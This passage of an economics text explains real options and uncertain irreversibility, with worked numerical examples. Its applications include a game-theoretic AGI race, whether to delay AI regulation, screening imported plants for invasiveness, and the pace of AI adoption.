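The value of waiting in all these examples depends on the opportunity still being there later. A financial option guarantees this by contract. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, points out that few real options come with such a guarantee. An oil lease or a patent may give one firm an exclusive right, but in most industries a competitor can take the opportunity first.

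In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and a lone firm should start it once it is worth 200. Suppose instead that two identical firms can start it and the first to do so gets everything. If both plan to wait until it is worth 200, either could take the whole project by investing at 199. The other would then do better to invest at 198, and so on. This stops only when the project is worth barely more than 100 and there is nothing left to gain by going first. Competition has then removed the value of waiting, and the firms follow the ordinary net present value rule.

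Even a modest risk from rivals can reverse a decision. In the land example, preserving the site and then learning its value was worth 64, and developing it now was worth 55. The owner should develop at once if there is more than about a 14 percent chance that a rival will seize the site during the wait and leave the owner with nothing.

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found the same tendency in markets where firms compete on output. Competition removed most of the value of waiting, and firms invested when net present value was close to zero. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, show that competition also limits the effect of uncertainty. As uncertainty grows, a lone investor's threshold for acting rises without limit, while that of a firm that fears being second stays bounded.

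Rivals don't always rush, however. In Weeds's model, two firms can start research on the same patent, and the first to start may not be the first to succeed. Starting early gives a firm a temporary lead but also prompts its rival to start sooner. In some conditions, each firm therefore holds back to avoid setting off a race, and both may wait longer than a lone firm would. So an option that others can also use may still be worth holding if using it would provoke a response that leaves everyone worse off.

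### Tan's model of a race to artificial general intelligence

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared danger may not restrain rivals in the same way. Tan's example is a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is aligned, meaning it does what its developers intend, and the first state wins a prize *V* while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both states are ruined, and each loses *D*.

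The expected payoff from deploying first is

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the expected payoff from letting the rival deploy is

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

The ruin term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving *πV* − *I*. A state should therefore deploy first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the ruin would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 40, deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80 percent, and each state would lose 200 in a ruin. Deploying first has an expected payoff of 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and following has an expected payoff of −40, so deploying first is better by 22 despite the expected loss. If each state would lose 400 instead, the payoffs fall to −58 and −80, and the difference is still 22.

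A state in this race would deploy for any prize above 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 62.5, or above 112.5 if the loss from ruin is 400. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as the danger grows. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone more afraid of ruin, would not slow the race.

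### The assumption behind the cancellation

The subtraction is correct, but it compares deploying only with waiting while the rival deploys immediately at the same risk. If the rival might also wait, waiting could prevent the ruin.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back if the first state does, and count the outcome as zero for both states if they both hold back. In the example with ruin at 200, waiting is then worth −(1 − *q*) × 40, and the advantage of deploying falls from 22 to 22 − 40*q*. The state should therefore wait if *q* is above 55 percent, or above 27.5 percent if ruin is a loss of 400. The shared danger no longer cancels out of the comparison between waiting and deploying, and the larger it is, the less the two states need to trust each other to hold back.

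Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. Tan notes that a larger *D* does deter a nuclear first strike, because a state that does not strike can expect to survive. In the algebra, the only relevant difference is that waiting is worth zero in the nuclear case and −(1 − *π*)*D* in the AGI case. Tan also accepts that a state would again weigh the full risk if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

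By definition, deploying has a negative expected value everywhere in the suicide region, so neither state would want to deploy if it were sure that the other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accordingly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better to defect whatever the other did. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation can be stable if the loss from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes states that have not begun to race, whereas once a race is under way each side has to take the other's acceleration as given. That may be true of some rivals, but the algebra can't establish it because it is one of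 the assumptions.

A better argument supports Tan's side. Suppose both states hold back while the prize grows, and each knows that the other will deploy once the prize passes 62.5, where deployment becomes profitable. Just before that point, deploying first is worth almost zero and following is worth −40, so each wants to deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, as it did for the two firms and their project. Restraint today is therefore fragile unless the states also expect restraint later, or expect safety research to remove most of the danger by then.

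The assumption of equal risk also matters. In Tan's model, systems become safer with more research time, so a rival that deployed later might do so more safely. If the rival's chance of alignment were 95 percent, following would be worth −10, better than the −18 from going first. If the rival were careless and had only a 70 percent chance, following would be worth −60, and fear of ruin would be a reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both sides may believe that they are the safer one, in which case at least one is wrong.

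The winner also may not take the whole prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner wouldn't obviously gain a decisive advantage. In the example with ruin at 200, Tan's formulas imply that the state that deployed second would need about 44 percent of the prize before the race became as cautious as a planner acting for both states. The other remedy Tan analyses is to make the deployer liable for an additional loss of twice *D* if its system is misaligned. A liability of *D* would close the suicide region as Tan defines it, and the second *D* accounts for the harm to the rival. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral on the scale of global ruin.

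### A race in which shared risk does count

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

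In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, and safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms face the hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the hazard is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the hazard is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

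Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety, and that the discount rate is 12 percent. Pacing is then worth about 14 times current annual profits. Racing is worth only 10 times current annual profits if it adds a constant 8 percent yearly chance of disaster. Both firms would rather pace together whenever that chance is above 5 percent, but each may still race if it expects the other to.

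Shared risk matters here because a firm that pauses can make both firms safer and can start again later. Tan's game ends with a single decisive deployment, so the two models partly describe different situations. Fudenberg and Koh's result applies better when firms release a series of systems and can see what their rivals are doing. They found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

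A reflection guardian may achieve little by blocking one developer if others are outside its authority. It would then impose all the losses from delay on the developer it controls without keeping the option open for humanity. A partial ban can still help if it makes rivals more willing to hold back, or if the developer it stops is the most dangerous one.

### Whether regulation is worth postponing

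The economics of waiting can also support an argument against regulating now. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option because they can pass a law on AI now or wait until they know more about the problems. Passing a law gives up some of that flexibility, so immediate net benefits alone don't justify it. Rinehart adds that AI would not go unregulated in the meantime, because consumer protection, product recalls, discrimination law and hundreds of federal documents already apply to it.

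This is the first half of Pindyck's conflict. It is a serious concern when a law would make firms spend money that they can't recover, or would be hard to repeal. But Rinehart doesn't estimate either of these, and he gives little attention to the other half, the lasting harm that a law might prevent. For existential risks, he argues that detection matters more than prevention. But detecting an irreversible harm has option value only while people can still stop it.

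The argument also treats the regulators' option as exclusive. While legislators wait, companies go on deploying systems, and people and businesses come to depend on them, which may make some rules much harder to introduce later. Rinehart himself notes that waiting also leaves companies uncertain about what the rules will be. By Bernanke's reasoning, a firm that expects important legal news soon has a reason to put off investing.

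Regulators can reduce the conflict by making a law easier to undo. In Pindyck's example, the government went from waiting to acting once it could recover three-quarters of the policy's cost. An expiry date could similarly make an AI law or a guardian's ban easier to undo, because keeping the rule would require a new decision. The rule would then be less likely to outlast the reason for it, but more likely to lapse while the danger remains.

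## Deciding when irreversibility is itself uncertain

The models so far assume that the decision maker knows whether an action is reversible. Often nobody knows until someone tries to reverse it. Mäler notes that many ecosystems have more than one stable state, and that shifts between them are frequently irreversible. When fertiliser from nearby farms turns a clear lake murky, the lake may clear again once the farmers use less, or it may stay murky for good. The farmers have to decide how much fertiliser to use before they know whether the lake would recover.

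Two works deal directly with *p*, the probability that the action is irreversible. Both study choices about how much to do, but they reach different conclusions about caution because they make different assumptions about what might be irreversible.

### What people may be unable to reverse

In *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, Viscusi (1985) considered a government choosing the initial scale of an environmental policy. The government can't reduce the scale later under downward irreversibility, can't increase it under upward irreversibility, and can't change it under complete irreversibility.

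Suppose a city is deciding how many hectares of shoreline to keep free of buildings as a flood buffer. The value of one more hectare is now 50 − *X*, where *X* is the size of the buffer in hectares, so the best size today is 50 hectares. In twenty years the value of one more hectare will be 100 − *X* if the sea has risen fast and −*X* if it has hardly risen, with equal probability, so the best size will be either 100 hectares or zero. The city will know how far the sea has risen before it chooses again.

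If the city can change the buffer freely, it should start with 50 hectares. But it may have to sign agreements with landowners that a court might later treat as permanent, and then it couldn't shrink the buffer. Or developers may build on the land next to the buffer, and then the city couldn't enlarge it. The table gives the best initial size in hectares.

| What the city may be unable to do later | *p* = 0 | *p* = ½ | *p* = 1 |
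|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the buffer | 50 | 40 | 33 |
| Enlarge the buffer | 50 | 60 | 67 |
| Change it at all | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Change it at all, with a 70 percent chance of a fast rise | 50 | 57 | 60 |

The pattern matches what Viscusi found. A chance of downward irreversibility lowers the best initial commitment, and a chance of upward irreversibility raises it. A chance of complete irreversibility can lower or raise it, depending on whether the city is more likely to regret having too much or too little.

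The chance that a decision is irreversible matters only if the city might later want to reverse it. If the best later size were either 60 or 100 hectares, the city would never want to shrink a 50-hectare buffer, so a permanent agreement with landowners would not affect the best starting size. According to Viscusi, a government should set today's marginal cost equal to the marginal benefit in the cases where it would keep its initial scale. The other cases don't count because it would change the scale in them anyway.

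A follow-up paper, *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988), compared the best policy with a myopic one, which ignores later periods. Irreversibility usually makes the best policy smaller, but the cost of changing the policy later can upset this. If every enlargement of the buffer required a new public inquiry, the city might start with a larger one to avoid paying for the inquiry later. If each unit of the policy will be worth more over time, the best initial scale is at least as large as the myopic one, and if each unit will be worth less, it is no larger.

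### Between the reversible and the irreversible case

Mäler studied only downward irreversibility, where someone may be unable to undo what they have done, and reached a more definite result. The best commitment lies between what would be best if the action were certainly reversible and what would be best if it were certainly irreversible, and it falls as *p* rises.

The proof is short. Let *X* be the amount done in the first period and *U*(*X*) its payoff in that period. Before the second period, the decision maker may receive news and then chooses a new total. Write *R* for the expected second-period payoff if they can choose any total, and *I*(*X*) for the expected payoff if the total can't be less than *X*. They should choose *X* to maximise

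*U*(*X*) + (1 − *p*)*R* + *pI*(*X*).

*R* doesn't depend on *X*, because someone who can reverse an action freely isn't affected later by how much of it they did. *I*(*X*) can only fall as *X* rises. Write *m*(*X*) for the amount by which one more unit lowers it, which is the average loss from being stuck with the last unit. The best commitment then satisfies

*U*′(*X*) = *p* × *m*(*X*),

where *U*′(*X*) is today's gain from the last unit. If *p* is zero, the decision maker should continue until another unit brings no gain today. If *p* is one, they should stop when today's gain no longer covers the whole average loss. For values in between, only a fraction *p* of the loss counts. With diminishing returns in both periods, today's gain falls and the average loss rises (or stays the same) as *X* grows, so a higher *p* means stopping earlier.

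For the earlier wetland planner, another drained hectare is worth 11 − *X* at first and *z* − *X* later, and the planner learns in between whether *z* is 10 or 0. Suppose now that restoring the land will be either free or impossible.

| Probability of irreversibility | Best number of hectares to drain at first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 7.3 |

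Averaging the two extremes would give the planner the wrong answer. At a probability of one half, the average is 9.2 hectares, but the best start is 8.8. Raising *p* from zero to one half lowers the best start by 2.2 hectares, and raising it from one half to one lowers it by only 1.5 more.

Mäler points out that this result doesn't depend on news. If the planner never learned *z*, the best starting area would still fall, from 11 hectares to 9 at a probability of one half and 8 at certainty. It falls because the planner expects to want less drained land in future than today and may not be able to restore the excess. The result is therefore more robust than the irreversibility effect, which concerns only the additional caution that expected news might justify.

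Mäler concludes that anyone unsure whether a change is reversible should be cautious and make a smaller one. That is correct for a wetland, but Viscusi's second case shows why it isn't a general rule. A city that may be unable to enlarge its flood buffer later should set aside more land at the start. A reflection guardian that always took caution to mean doing less would be wrong whenever people could easily stop a programme but might never be able to expand it.

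### A rule for yes-or-no choices

A guardian often has to allow or block an action as a whole. The rule below for such choices is derived here from the standard two-period model, not taken from Viscusi or Mäler.

Let *b* be what people gain by acting now instead of waiting one period, leaving aside any lasting loss. The action proves bad with probability *q*, and everyone will know whether it is bad before the next period. If it is bad, people undo it if they can, and we assume for now that they lose nothing by doing so. If they can't undo it, they lose *L*. People who wait avoid this loss because they won't act if the action is bad.

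Acting now therefore has three possible results, compared with waiting:

- The action proves good (probability 1 − *q*), and people gain *b*.
- It proves bad but they can undo it (probability *q*(1 − *p*)), and they still gain *b*.
- It proves bad and they can't undo it (probability *pq*), and they gain *b* but lose *L*.

On average, acting now is better by *b* − *pqL*. People should act now only if *b* is greater than *pqL*, which means that *p* has to be below a critical probability of

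*p*\* = *b* / (*qL*).

Suppose that acting early gains 2, the chance that the action proves bad is 20 percent, and the lasting loss would be 100. The critical probability is then 2 / (0.2 × 100), or 10 percent. If *p* is 5 percent, acting now is better by 1. If *p* is 20 percent, it is worse by 2.

The same rule applies to the earlier choice between developing and preserving a site. Developing at once gains 15 but carries a 0.4 chance of a regret of 60, so the critical probability of irreversibility is 15 / (0.4 × 60), or 62.5 percent. If the authority had thought there was an even chance that it could restore the site at no cost, it should have developed it instead of waiting.

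The rule assumes that bad actions are no more likely than good ones to be irreversible. This is often wrong, because the same feature can make an action both harmful and hard to undo. For example, a plant that spreads quickly does more damage and is harder to remove. The correct *p* is the probability that people couldn't undo the action *if it proved bad*. Suppose 8 percent of actions of some kind are irreversible, which is below the 10 percent limit, but all of them are among the 20 percent that prove bad. Then 40 percent of the bad ones are irreversible. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8, four times what people gain by acting early.

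### When undoing the action costs something

People can rarely undo an action for nothing. Let *c* be the cost of undoing a bad one, where *c* is less than *L*. Acting now is then better only if

*b* > *q*(*pL* + (1 − *p*)*c*),

and the critical probability becomes

*p*\* = (*b* − *qc*) / (*q*(*L* − *c*)).

With the same figures as before:

| Cost of undoing a bad action | Critical probability of irreversibility |
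|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 2.2% |
| 10 or more | None: wait even if people can certainly undo it |

A loss of 5 from undoing a bad action is only a twentieth of the lasting loss, but it nearly halves the risk of irreversibility that people should accept. When *p* is low, people can undo most bad actions, so they suffer the smaller loss far more often than the larger one. If the smaller loss is 10, the expected loss from undoing the action, 0.2 × 10, already cancels the whole gain from acting early.

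The cost of undoing should include any harm done in the meantime. If a water company adds a new chemical to the supply, it may be able to flush the pipes in a day, but people may have been drinking the chemical for a year before anyone notices a problem. A guardian that asked only whether the company could remove the chemical would set *c* far too low.

### What a test of reversibility is worth

If the answer depends on *p*, people may want to learn more about reversibility before they act. Engineers might check whether they could shut a system down, or biologists might study whether a released species would die out without regular restocking.

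Viscusi found that the highest value a policymaker can attain is a convex function of the probability of irreversibility. In the yes-or-no example, acting now is worth 2 − 20*p* and waiting is worth zero. The graph of the better option slopes down to zero at a *p* of 10 percent and is flat from there on. A perfect test would let people act in every case where they could undo the action and wait in every other case, which is worth 2 × (1 − *p*). The test is worth the difference between the two:

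| Probability of irreversibility | Best choice without a test | Value without a test | Value with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Act | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| 5% | Act | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | Either | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 50% | Wait | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Wait | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The test is most valuable at the critical probability, where it is worth 1.8. At lower probabilities, people would act without the test, so it helps only by catching the occasional irreversible action. At higher probabilities, they would wait, so it helps only by identifying actions they could safely take now. A guardian with a limited research budget should therefore spend it on borderline cases, and not necessarily on the actions that look most dangerous, because it would probably block those whatever the test showed.

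A test also takes time. Suppose it takes half of the waiting period, so that people who act after a good result gain 1 instead of 2. At a *p* of 10 percent, the test is still worth 0.9. At 5 percent, testing first yields 0.95 and acting at once yields 1, so people should skip the test.

People could instead test whether the action is bad. A lasting loss occurs only if an action is both bad and irreversible, so ruling out either rules out the loss. At a *p* of 10 percent, a perfect test for badness would clear 80 percent of actions and be worth 1.6, while a perfect test for reversibility would clear 90 percent and be worth 1.8. The higher value of the reversibility test is encouraging for a long reflection, in which the guardian might not know for centuries whether an action was good. It may be much easier to find out whether people could stop a practice than whether they will eventually disapprove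 of it.

### False alarms and misses

No real test of reversibility will be perfect. Suppose that 1 percent of proposed actions are irreversible. The test flags 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 proposed actions, the results would be:

| | Irreversible | Reversible | Total | Share that are irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
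| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.11% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Most of the flagged actions are reversible, even though the test correctly classifies at least 90 percent of reversible actions and at least 90 percent of irreversible ones. Reversible actions are so much more common that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the irreversible actions that are flagged.

If the lasting loss is 100, a guardian should still block the flagged actions and allow the rest. The flagged actions have a 15.4 percent chance of being irreversible, which is above the critical 10 percent, while the others have only a 0.11 percent chance. Over the 10,000 actions, this policy gains 18,630, compared with 18,000 from allowing everything and 19,800 from using a perfect test. The imperfect test therefore achieves about a third of the possible improvement.

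Now suppose the lasting loss is 10,000. The critical probability falls to 2 / (0.2 × 10,000), or 0.1 percent. Even the actions the test has cleared are slightly riskier than that, so the guardian should block every action. The test is now worthless because its result can't change the guardian's decision.

The size of the loss also determines which errors matter most. With a loss of 100, the test falls short of a perfect one by 1,170, of which 990 comes from false alarms and 180 from misses, so the guardian should try to reduce false alarms. With a loss of 10,000, eliminating every false alarm would not help, because the cleared actions would still have a 0.101 percent chance of being irreversible, which is too high for the guardian to allow them. But if the test caught 91 of the 100 irreversible actions instead of 90, the chance would fall to 0.096 percent, and the guardian could allow more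 than 9,400 actions that it would otherwise block.

A decision that depends on one case in a hundred is fragile, and a second test would help more. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently. With a loss of 100, the guardian should retest the 585 flagged actions. The second test will clear about 479 of them, and the guardian can allow these because only 1.9 percent will be irreversible. With a loss of 10,000, the guardian should retest the actions that passed. About 8,936 of them will pass again, and on average only one of these will be irreversible. That is a chance of about 0.011 percent, well below the limit.

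These benefits depend on the two tests making different mistakes. Two expert panels that ask the same questions and rely on the same evidence will tend to miss the same cases, so the second may add very little.

### Screening plants at the border

Countries that import garden plants face this problem regularly. Most imported plants are harmless, but a few escape from gardens and spread, and people may never be able to remove them. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* (Conser, Seebacher and colleagues, 2015) reports that the nursery and landscape industry has introduced more than 50,000 ornamental species to the United States, of which between 0.1 and 1 percent have become invasive.

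Officials can decide how much risk to accept by comparing what a plant is worth with the damage it might do. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017) estimates that trade in a new plant brings benefits of $410,000 and that an invasion causes losses of $9.32 million. Dividing the first by the second gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 4.4 percent. A lower pair of estimates, $281,000 and $6.39 million, gives the same limit. This is a simpler form of the critical-probability rule, with a single probability of invasion in place of *p* times *q*.

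The slides also describe a statistical model that caught 59 percent of weeds and wrongly flagged 23 percent of other plants. Even with this modest accuracy, the expected net benefit was between $100,000 and $140,000 per species. With those error rates and the 4.4 percent limit, the model can improve on a blanket policy only if between about 2 and 8 percent of proposed plants would become weeds. Below that range, officials should admit even the flagged plants, and above it they should reject even the unflagged ones.

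The best-known screen is Australia's, which has 49 questions about a plant's biology and history. According to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, officials accept a plant that scores below one, reject a plant that scores above six, and evaluate the rest further before deciding.

Conser and colleagues report that the Australian system correctly identifies 90 to 100 percent of invasive plants but only 21 to 75 percent of harmless ones. They explain that false alarms are acceptable in a border screen because admitting an invader does much more harm than excluding a harmless plant. This justifies some false alarms, but how many depends on the base rate, the share of proposed plants that would become invasive.

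If the base rate is 1 percent, about 1 to 4 percent of the plants that such a screen flags would be invaders. This is below the 4.4 percent limit, so on the American figures officials should admit the flagged plants. If the base rate is 5 percent, with the same screen and costs, about 6 to 17 percent of the flagged plants would be invaders, and officials should keep them out. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung likewise found that the base rate strongly affects the probability that a plant with a given score on the Australian test will become a weed.

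This helps explain why experts disagree about screening. The *Calculator* paper cites an economic analysis in which the Australian system became profitable within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. The review *Weed risk assessment* concludes that screens are usually not accurate enough given the low base rates, even after allowing for the costs and benefits of each decision. Both could be right, because a screen may be worthwhile for plants from weedy families but not for a general collection of garden flowers.

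Even a screen with high reported accuracy can be wrong about most of the plants it flags if invasive plants are rare. Conser and colleagues designed a 19-question screen for the nursery industry and tested it on 92 plants. It was 93 percent accurate for invasive plants and 97 percent accurate for harmless ones, counting every plant that needed further evaluation as an error. Because 56 of the 92 plants were known invaders, about 98 percent of the flagged plants were invasive. With the same error rates, only about a quarter of flagged plants would be invasive if the base rate were 1 percent, and about 3 percent if it were 0.1 percent.

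*Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) gives other reasons to doubt such results. Researchers often test a screen on plants that are widely known to be weeds, and they may drop species they know too little about. Some plants become invasive only hundreds of years after their introduction, so a plant that researchers count as harmless may not have spread yet.

A guardian's test of reversibility would be open to the same criticisms. Researchers would have to develop it using past actions whose reversibility is now known, while the guardian would use it on new ones. Several questions in the nursery screen are about whether a plant is already invasive elsewhere. There is no equivalent information for an action that nobody has taken, and there may be no reliable base rate either.

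### Labels, base rates and unlimited losses

One way to misuse these results is to classify an action as either reversible or irreversible and set *p* to zero or one. Laws and policies encourage this when they refer to "irreversible harm" without further detail. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that some statements of the precautionary principle explicitly refer to irreversibility, although the concept remains poorly defined.

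Labeling an uncertain case either reversible or irreversible can lead to a worse decision. If a wetland has an even chance of being restorable, it is best to start by draining 8.8 hectares. A planner who called the drainage irreversible would start with 7.3 hectares and lose about 1.3 in expected value, while one who called it reversible would start with 11 and lose about 3.2. In the yes-or-no example with a lasting loss of 100, calling an action irreversible when *p* is 5 percent means giving up an expected gain of 1, and calling it reversible when *p* is 20 percent means accepting an expected loss of 2.

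The guardian could also confuse the probability that the test flags an irreversible action with the probability that a flagged action is irreversible. In the example, the first is 90 percent and the second is 15.4 percent. With a lasting loss of 50, the critical probability is 20 percent, so the guardian should allow flagged actions, but it would block them if it used the 90 percent figure. With a loss of 100, blocking them is the right decision, so the guardian would be right by luck.

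The opposite mistake is to ignore a warning because most warnings are false. When the loss is 100, about 85 percent of flagged actions are reversible, but the guardian should still block them all because the remaining 15 percent exceeds the critical probability, even though it is below one half.

A harder problem arises when someone claims that the possible loss has no limit. As *L* grows, the critical probability approaches zero, and no test that sometimes misses can justify an action. The guardian would then block every action with any chance of being both bad and irreversible, and estimating *p* would be pointless.

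Mäler discusses a similar difficulty with health risks. Perhaps no sum of money would compensate someone for getting lung cancer. If so, even a tiny risk of lung cancer has an infinite expected cost. But smokers take this risk, and Mäler takes this as a sign that the usual way of measuring costs may not suit such cases. Smokers may be making a mistake, but a person who refused every risk of death, whatever the benefit, could hardly do everyday things such as crossing a road.

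An unlimited loss also causes trouble if waiting is dangerous. Suppose waiting has a probability *r* of causing a loss as large as *L*, perhaps because people would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Acting now is then better if

*b* + *rL* > *pqL*.

If *L* is infinite, both sides are infinite and the comparison gives no answer. If *L* is finite but very large, *b* hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether *r* is greater than *pq*. If *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 20 percent, acting is better when waiting has more than a 0.2 percent chance of an equally large loss. A guardian that considered vast losses only on the side of acting would always decide to wait, and would be wrong whenever waiting was more dangerous.

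A guardian that uses a finite *L* still has to consider the combined risk of the actions it allows. In the example with a lasting loss of 100, it allows 9,415 actions. About 10 of these are irreversible, and on average 2 of those prove bad. That average loss of 200 is acceptable against a total gain of 18,830 if the losses are separate, like two ruined lakes among thousands of healthy ones. But if one such loss would also wipe out the gains from all the other actions, the roughly 89 percent chance of at least one is too high, and the guardian would have to limit the total risk across all the actions it allows. Judging each action separately also fails when actions that would be harmless alone combine to cross an unseen tipping point.

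## Learning by waiting or by small trials

Most of the arguments for delay so far have relied on learning by waiting, where information arrives over time whether or not anyone acts. But some information comes only from acting. An oil company has to explore the seabed to find out how much oil lies under it. The case for delay is weaker when people can learn only by acting. They may also have a third choice, to act on a small scale and see what happens.

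### Freeman's other objection

Freeman's 1984 article on quasi-option value made the mistake described earlier, but it also made a better argument. Freeman showed that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions change if an authority can get the relevant information only by developing some of the land. Fisher and Hanemann agreed in their reply. They called this case dependent learning, and they called the original case, in which information arrives whether or not any land is developed, independent learning.

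Take the site where developing now is worth 55 and waiting for news is worth 64. Suppose the news no longer arrives by itself, but the authority will get it by developing a tenth of the site. Payoffs are proportional to area.

| Plan | If the site is valuable (0.4) | If the site is ordinary (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop everything now | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Preserve everything and learn nothing | 100 | 10 | 46 |
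| Develop a tenth, then decide about the rest | 95.5 | 41.5 | 63.1 |

Waiting is now the worst of the three plans, and the trial is the best. The trial is worth only 0.9 less than waiting was when the news arrived without any building. That difference is the expected loss from building on a tenth of a site that may turn out to be valuable, minus what that tenth earns in the first period.

Fisher and Hanemann thought the practical importance of this depended on two questions of fact. One is whether development is the only way to learn. It probably is for oil off the California coast, where companies have to drill exploratory wells. But in most decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, the main uncertainty was about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, such as a plant's medicinal value, and scientists can study those without building anything.

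The value of a trial also depends on how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman assumed that any amount would do, which makes the smallest possible trial the best one. If instead the chance of getting the information equals the share of the site that the authority develops, the best trial covers three-quarters of the site and is worth about 56.1, only slightly more than the 55 from developing everything. A trial is much better than full commitment only if the authority can learn a lot from a small one.

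### How fast to adopt a new technology

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Economists were also asking whether society should adopt AI slowly until people knew more about the harms. Their answers differed mainly because they made different assumptions about how people would learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes learning by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) describes this as a model in which time alone gradually reveals whether the technology is harmful. Adoption is irreversible with some probability, meaning that people who have started using the technology can't go back to the old one. This makes slow adoption attractive, because it leaves fewer people stuck with a harmful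 technology and doesn't slow down the learning.

Gans changed the assumption about learning. In his model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If no harm appears, people become more confident that the technology is harmless. He examined one case in which society can abandon the technology in the second period and another in which adoption can never fall below its first-period level.

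A numerical example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose that, without discounting, full adoption brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and also does damage of 40 in each if the technology is harmful. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period for an optimist, who puts that chance at 20 percent, and a pessimist, who puts it at 28 percent. In the rows on learning by waiting, if the technology is harmful, researchers have a 50 percent chance of discovering this before the second period.

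| How people learn | Can they abandon the technology? | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | 0% | 0% |
| By doing | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | No | 67% | 43% |

When adoption is irreversible and learning comes from waiting, the optimist switches from adopting everywhere to adopting nowhere, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay. The pessimist switches from adopting nowhere to adopting everywhere when adoption is reversible and learning comes from doing. The pessimist expects full adoption to lose 1.2 in the first period, but there is a 72 percent chance that the technology proves harmless and yields 10 in the second.

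The last row is a compromise. Wider use makes any harm more likely to come to light, but also leaves society with more of a harmful technology that it can't give up. The optimist slows down, while the pessimist speeds up if the chance of harm is low enough. Gans's formula sets that limit too high. Under his condition, a pessimist with these figures would adopt a little of the technology whenever the chance of harm is below 33 percent. But Gans didn't check whether partial adoption was better than none, and above about 29 percent it isn't.

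Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, not the end of civilisation. Laboratory tests may be a poor substitute for real use here because they can't show how millions of people will change their behaviour in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm could seem harmless in a short test and still have wide effects after its release. If a technology could do enormous damage the first time it went wrong, even a small chance of that damage would rule out learning by doing in the model.

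He also pointed out that learning is of little use if society has no alternative by the time a harm appears. One design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is practically impossible. Governments can make it easier to abandon the dominant design later by funding research on neglected ones.

### Pilots that build skill

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares immediate deployment, a pilot and waiting from a single company's point of view. The irreversible element is the money the company spends on deploying an AI system, which it can't recover. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI companies, and his figures are illustrations, not estimates.

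In his model, a company's income from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the available models. The company in his main example has a skill of 0.8, and today's models have a quality of 1. Full deployment costs 2. Quality in the next period is uncertain but will average 1.8, and a system installed today would gain only a fifth of the improvement. Deploying now is therefore worth −0.098. Waiting is worth 0.014, since deployment will pay only if quality reaches 2.5. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's skill to 1.2, so later deployment will pay if quality reaches about 1.7. The pilot is therefore worth 0.117, the most of the three options.

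The pilot is worthwhile because it makes the company better at using whatever models arrive. The company learns nothing about future models from it, but will see those in the next period anyway. A demonstration that impressed the board but taught the staff nothing they could use with the next model would be worth less than waiting.

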